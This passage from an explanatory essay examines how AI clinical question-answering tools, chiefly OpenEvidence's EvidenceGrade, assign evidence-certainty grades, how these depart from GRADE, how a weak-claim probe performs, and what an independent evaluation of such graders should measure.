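The same system could copy a guideline's recommendation into a separate sentence, such as "The panel makes a weak recommendation to offer drug X." Keeping it separate would stop a strong recommendation from making the evidence look better than it is. Including the recommendation would also help clinicians who want advice as well as evidence, as most did in the 2018 trial with strong and weak GRADE recommendations.

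### How retrieval can fail

Copying a grade fails most obviously when the grade was given for a different question. For example, copying a grade for adults under 75 unchanged would overstate the certainty for a patient of 90. If the population or comparison differs, the system should print the difference beside the grade, as in "high certainty in adults under 75; the trials didn't include older people".

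A grade can also be out of date. If reviewers graded the evidence for drug X "low" when only the 80-patient trial existed, the grade was reasonable then but became wrong once the five large trials appeared. A retrieval system that copied it would understate the evidence. The answer should therefore give the date of the reviewers' last search, and the system should look for large trials published since then.

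In *OpenEvidence and AAO-HNSF Pioneer a New Model for Updating Clinical Practice Guidelines*, AAO-HNSF and OpenEvidence describe one way to find outdated recommendations. The American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Foundation (AAO-HNSF) publishes guidelines on ear, nose and throat conditions. OpenEvidence's software compares the foundation's recommendations with current research and flags those that new evidence reaffirms or gives reason to revise. The foundation has applied the method to several guidelines. The announcement gives no figures for how many outdated recommendations the software catches or misses. Still, the method is sensible because the software only flags recommendations, and people review them.

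Retrieval can't supply a grade if no expert has graded the evidence. This will often be the case, because formal graded reviews cover "only a fraction" of clinicians' questions, according to OpenEvidence (2026). The honest output is then "no published grade found", followed by a description of the studies, such as "the only trial had 80 patients, and its results are compatible with both a large benefit and some harm". A system built to always show a grade might borrow one from a similar drug, which would be worse than showing none because readers would have no reason to doubt it.

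### How EvidenceGrade works

A separate grader can rate the studies itself. One example is OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade, released on 10 July 2026. The company calls it a "novel method that builds on the GRADE framework" and describes it as a complement to traditional reviews and a "starting point".

OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade software first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, it looks for a clear claim about evidence and filters out simple definitions and tasks such as summarising. "Does drug X prevent second strokes?" should pass, but "What is a stroke?" should not. In a later press release, OpenEvidence (2026) says that EvidenceGrade works "on every answer", which is hard to reconcile with that filter unless the company counts answers marked as ungraded.

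The software then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the model learned to weigh the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question. The model then assigns a letter grade. The descriptions below paraphrase the company's own.

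| Letter | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question: randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective studies or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, stand-in outcomes, moderate imprecision, or observational evidence about a treatment |
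| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious limitations of several kinds |
| D | Case reports, case series, preclinical data, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The software can't assign a grade |

Published accounts differ on what the letter grade applies to. TechTarget describes a grade for each paper, while Fierce Healthcare describes scores for the papers and a final letter for the evidence behind the answer. The difference matters to a doctor who sees a single A and has to decide whether it applies to one paper or to all the evidence behind the answer.

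### How it departs from GRADE

GRADE rates each outcome separately. In the invented table, the evidence is high certainty for strokes, moderate for deaths and low for bleeding. A single letter for the whole answer can match only one of those grades. If the software gives an A because of the stroke results, the doctor may trust the sentence about bleeding too much, while a C may lead the doctor to trust the sentence about strokes too little.

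The letters also seem more generous than GRADE in some cases. For a treatment, GRADE normally starts non-randomised studies at low certainty, but EvidenceGrade lists observational evidence about a treatment under B, which the company describes as moderate. It also lists "modest sample sizes" under B. Taken literally, the description would allow a B for the 80-patient trial of drug X if its methods were sound, because a C requires serious limitations of several kinds. GRADE raters would probably lower the trial two levels for imprecision alone, to low certainty. The software may be stricter than the description, but a doctor who knows GRADE could still misread the letter.

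Giving an A for "the best achievable designs" raises a different difficulty, because the standard changes with the question. If nobody can run a randomised trial in a very rare disease, a good registry may be the best evidence anyone will ever get. Doctors might find that useful to know, but such evidence can still leave a lot of doubt about the effect, and GRADE measures that doubt.

Full GRADE also relies on a systematic search. EvidenceGrade rates whatever papers its search retrieves, and Nadler's description doesn't mention publication bias. iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from a competitor, reports that OpenEvidence acknowledges that the search may miss studies, especially negative ones. OpenEvidence also reportedly acknowledges that the software may treat several papers on the same patients as independent confirmation, or count a meta-analysis and the trials inside it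 as separate evidence. For example, an answer about drug X that cited a meta-analysis of three trials and the trials themselves would seem to have four agreeing sources, although all the data came from the three trials.

A grade for the evidence is still useful. A reader who sees a D on an answer about a fashionable supplement learns that the evidence is weak, which the prose might have concealed. But the grade doesn't correct the answer, which could deserve an A for its evidence and still exaggerate a drug's benefit, omit the risk of bleeding, or recommend the drug to the wrong patients. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) makes this distinction for its question-answering tool, AskTrip, which scores the strength of the evidence and the quality of the answer separately. A well-written answer that accurately reports that there is almost no evidence deserves a high score for quality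 and a low one for strength, which a single letter can't show.

### Has anyone validated the letters?

No independent comparison of EvidenceGrade's letter grades with trained raters' grades appears to be public, and the company's launch announcement gives no accuracy figures. Another automated grader disagreed with human raters on more than a third of Cochrane reviews, so it is reasonable to ask for accuracy figures for EvidenceGrade.

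Outside researchers have studied OpenEvidence's answers, which is different from testing how well it grades evidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, calls the evidence heterogeneous, and those evaluations came before EvidenceGrade. A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better than OpenEvidence on several medical tests. OpenEvidence disputed the tests and accused the researchers of a conflict of interest. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that correspondence in the same journal later questioned how broadly the study's conclusions apply. Even if the study is right, a tool that writes worse answers than its rivals could still grade evidence well.

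Days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached a researcher to run a new study, according to a STAT report described by TechTarget. The company reportedly supplied the data, paid the physicians who answered the survey and helped plan the data collection. The resulting preprint found that physicians scored OpenEvidence highest on every measure, and the company didn't disclose its role. A convincing test of EvidenceGrade would need to be strictly independent, with outside researchers choosing the questions, paying the raters and publishing the results whatever they showed.

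Researchers would also have to account for the Cochrane licence. If the software retrieves a review that rates the evidence as "moderate certainty", it can match Cochrane's grade by copying those words. Copying is fine in everyday use and arguably the best thing the software could do, but it doesn't show that the software can grade evidence nobody has graded before, which is the main reason for building it. Researchers could hide the review and supply only the trials. It would be better to record the software's letter grades for questions Cochrane is still working on, then compare them with the reviewers' grades on publication.

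### Flagging weak claims

The last remedy is to flag claims for further checking instead of giving each an exact grade. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe that separates claims graded low or very low, which he counted as weak, from the rest. The probe does this without searching for evidence.

| Measure | Median flag (range across models) | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 69.2% (64.6% to 73.9%) | 50% |
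| AUPRC | 83.9% (80.3% to 86.9%) | 72.9% |
| Accuracy | 70.6% (67.1% to 76.0%) | 72.9% |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are weak, and recall is the share of weak claims that are flagged. Flagging more claims raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall.

Suppose a probe ranks five claims from most to least suspicious, and the correct labels in that order are weak, weak, strong, weak, strong. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first weak claim, 2 out of 2 at the second, and 3 out of 4 at the third. AUPRC is commonly calculated as the average of these three figures, which here is about 92%.

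Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common weak claims are. Weak claims make up 72.9% of Tayebi Arasteh's test set, so a random ranking would score about 72.9%. His median AUPRC of 83.9% is 11 points better than chance, which is a real improvement but much less impressive than 83.9% looks alone.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for a probe that flags claims for clinicians to check. Flagging every claim is more accurate than the median probe, but it doesn't help a clinician, who would still have to check them all.

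The large share of weak claims also limits how much a flag can help in practice. A clinician with time to check 10% of the test set, or 309 claims, would find at most 309 of the 2,255 weak ones, about 14%, even with a perfect flag. To catch 80% of the weak claims, a perfect flag would have to mark 58% of all claims.

A flag for weak claims would be less precise where such claims are rarer. An AUROC of 69% roughly allows a flag that catches 60% of weak claims and wrongly marks 32% of the others. Among 1,000 claims with the test set's mix, it would mark 437 weak claims and 87 others, so 83% of its alarms would be right. If only 200 of the 1,000 claims were weak, it would mark 120 weak claims and 256 others, so 68% of its alarms would be false and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it.

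Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that a plain text classifier flags weak claims about as well. Both kinds of flag rely mainly on vocabulary, so they are easy to fool. Editing a claim's style could change its score even if the evidence stayed the same, and so could differences in wording in a new kind of document.

Because a flag doesn't need an expert grade for a claim, it scores every claim, including those about drugs that didn't exist when its training data were collected. Those scores look the same as any others. The safest use of a flag is to decide which claims a retrieval system or a person should check first. Even then, the absence of a flag doesn't mean that a claim's evidence has been checked.

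### What an evaluation should measure

An evaluation should first measure how well the system's grades agree with those of trained raters for each outcome. It should use at least two raters and report kappa for each pair. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* also suggests reporting results separately for questions about diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and harm. Its author has a commercial interest in the answer, but the suggestion is sound because good results on common treatments could otherwise hide poor ones on rare side effects, where evidence is limited and a mistake may matter more.

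Researchers should also report how often the system declines to grade. A retrieval system that answers only when it finds a perfect match may be right 98% of the time but cover 10% of questions, while a separate grader may cover 90% and be right 65% of the time. A hospital choosing between them would need to know both accuracy and coverage. It would also need to know whether each system responds to questions it doesn't grade with a clear "no published grade found" or with fluent prose that sounds certain.

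Evaluations should report how often a system grades evidence too high and how often too low. Suppose two systems each match the experts on 80 of 100 outcomes. The first grades the remaining 20 too high, while the second grades five too high and 15 too low. They are equally accurate, but the first will encourage doctors to use unproven treatments and the second will discourage them from using some that work. The effect also depends on the outcome, because overstating the evidence for a side effect makes a drug look worse. Evaluations should therefore report these errors separately for benefits and harms, and give a separate count of errors of two or more levels.

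A correct grade does little good if readers misunderstand it. Researchers can test understanding directly because GRADE defines its levels. Participants could read "drug X may slightly increase major bleeding" and choose which of the four definitions applies. They could also read an answer that says a treatment doesn't work, with an A beside it, and say whether they would prescribe the treatment. Anyone who says yes has mistaken a grade for the evidence for a recommendation. Researchers should test letters, GRADE's phrases and plain sentences such as "we can't be sure, because only 80 people took part" in the same way, with patients as well as clinicians.

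Stated grades should ultimately be judged by whether they help people make better decisions. OpenEvidence accepts this standard for its own products, arguing in a company blog post quoted in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* that an answer is good "if it helps a physician make a better decision". A study could randomly give clinicians written cases with no grade, a correct grade, a grade that is too high or one that is too low. It would need the wrong grades because every system will sometimes produce them, and a display that improves decisions when it is right may do more damage when it is wrong. Researchers should also record whether participants open the sources, because in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a diagram of the AI's uncertainty opened sources less often.

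The participants should include clinicians working outside their own field, because a surgeon asking about a heart drug may be no better than a patient at noticing that a grade is too high. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a *JAMA* study, co-written by OpenEvidence employees, of 271 million OpenEvidence queries from 2024 to mid-2026. About half of physicians' use was for clinical decisions, and about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics.

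If 70% of decisions are correct without a grade and a good display raises that to 75%, such a trial would need about 1,250 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more decisions if each clinician worked through several cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.
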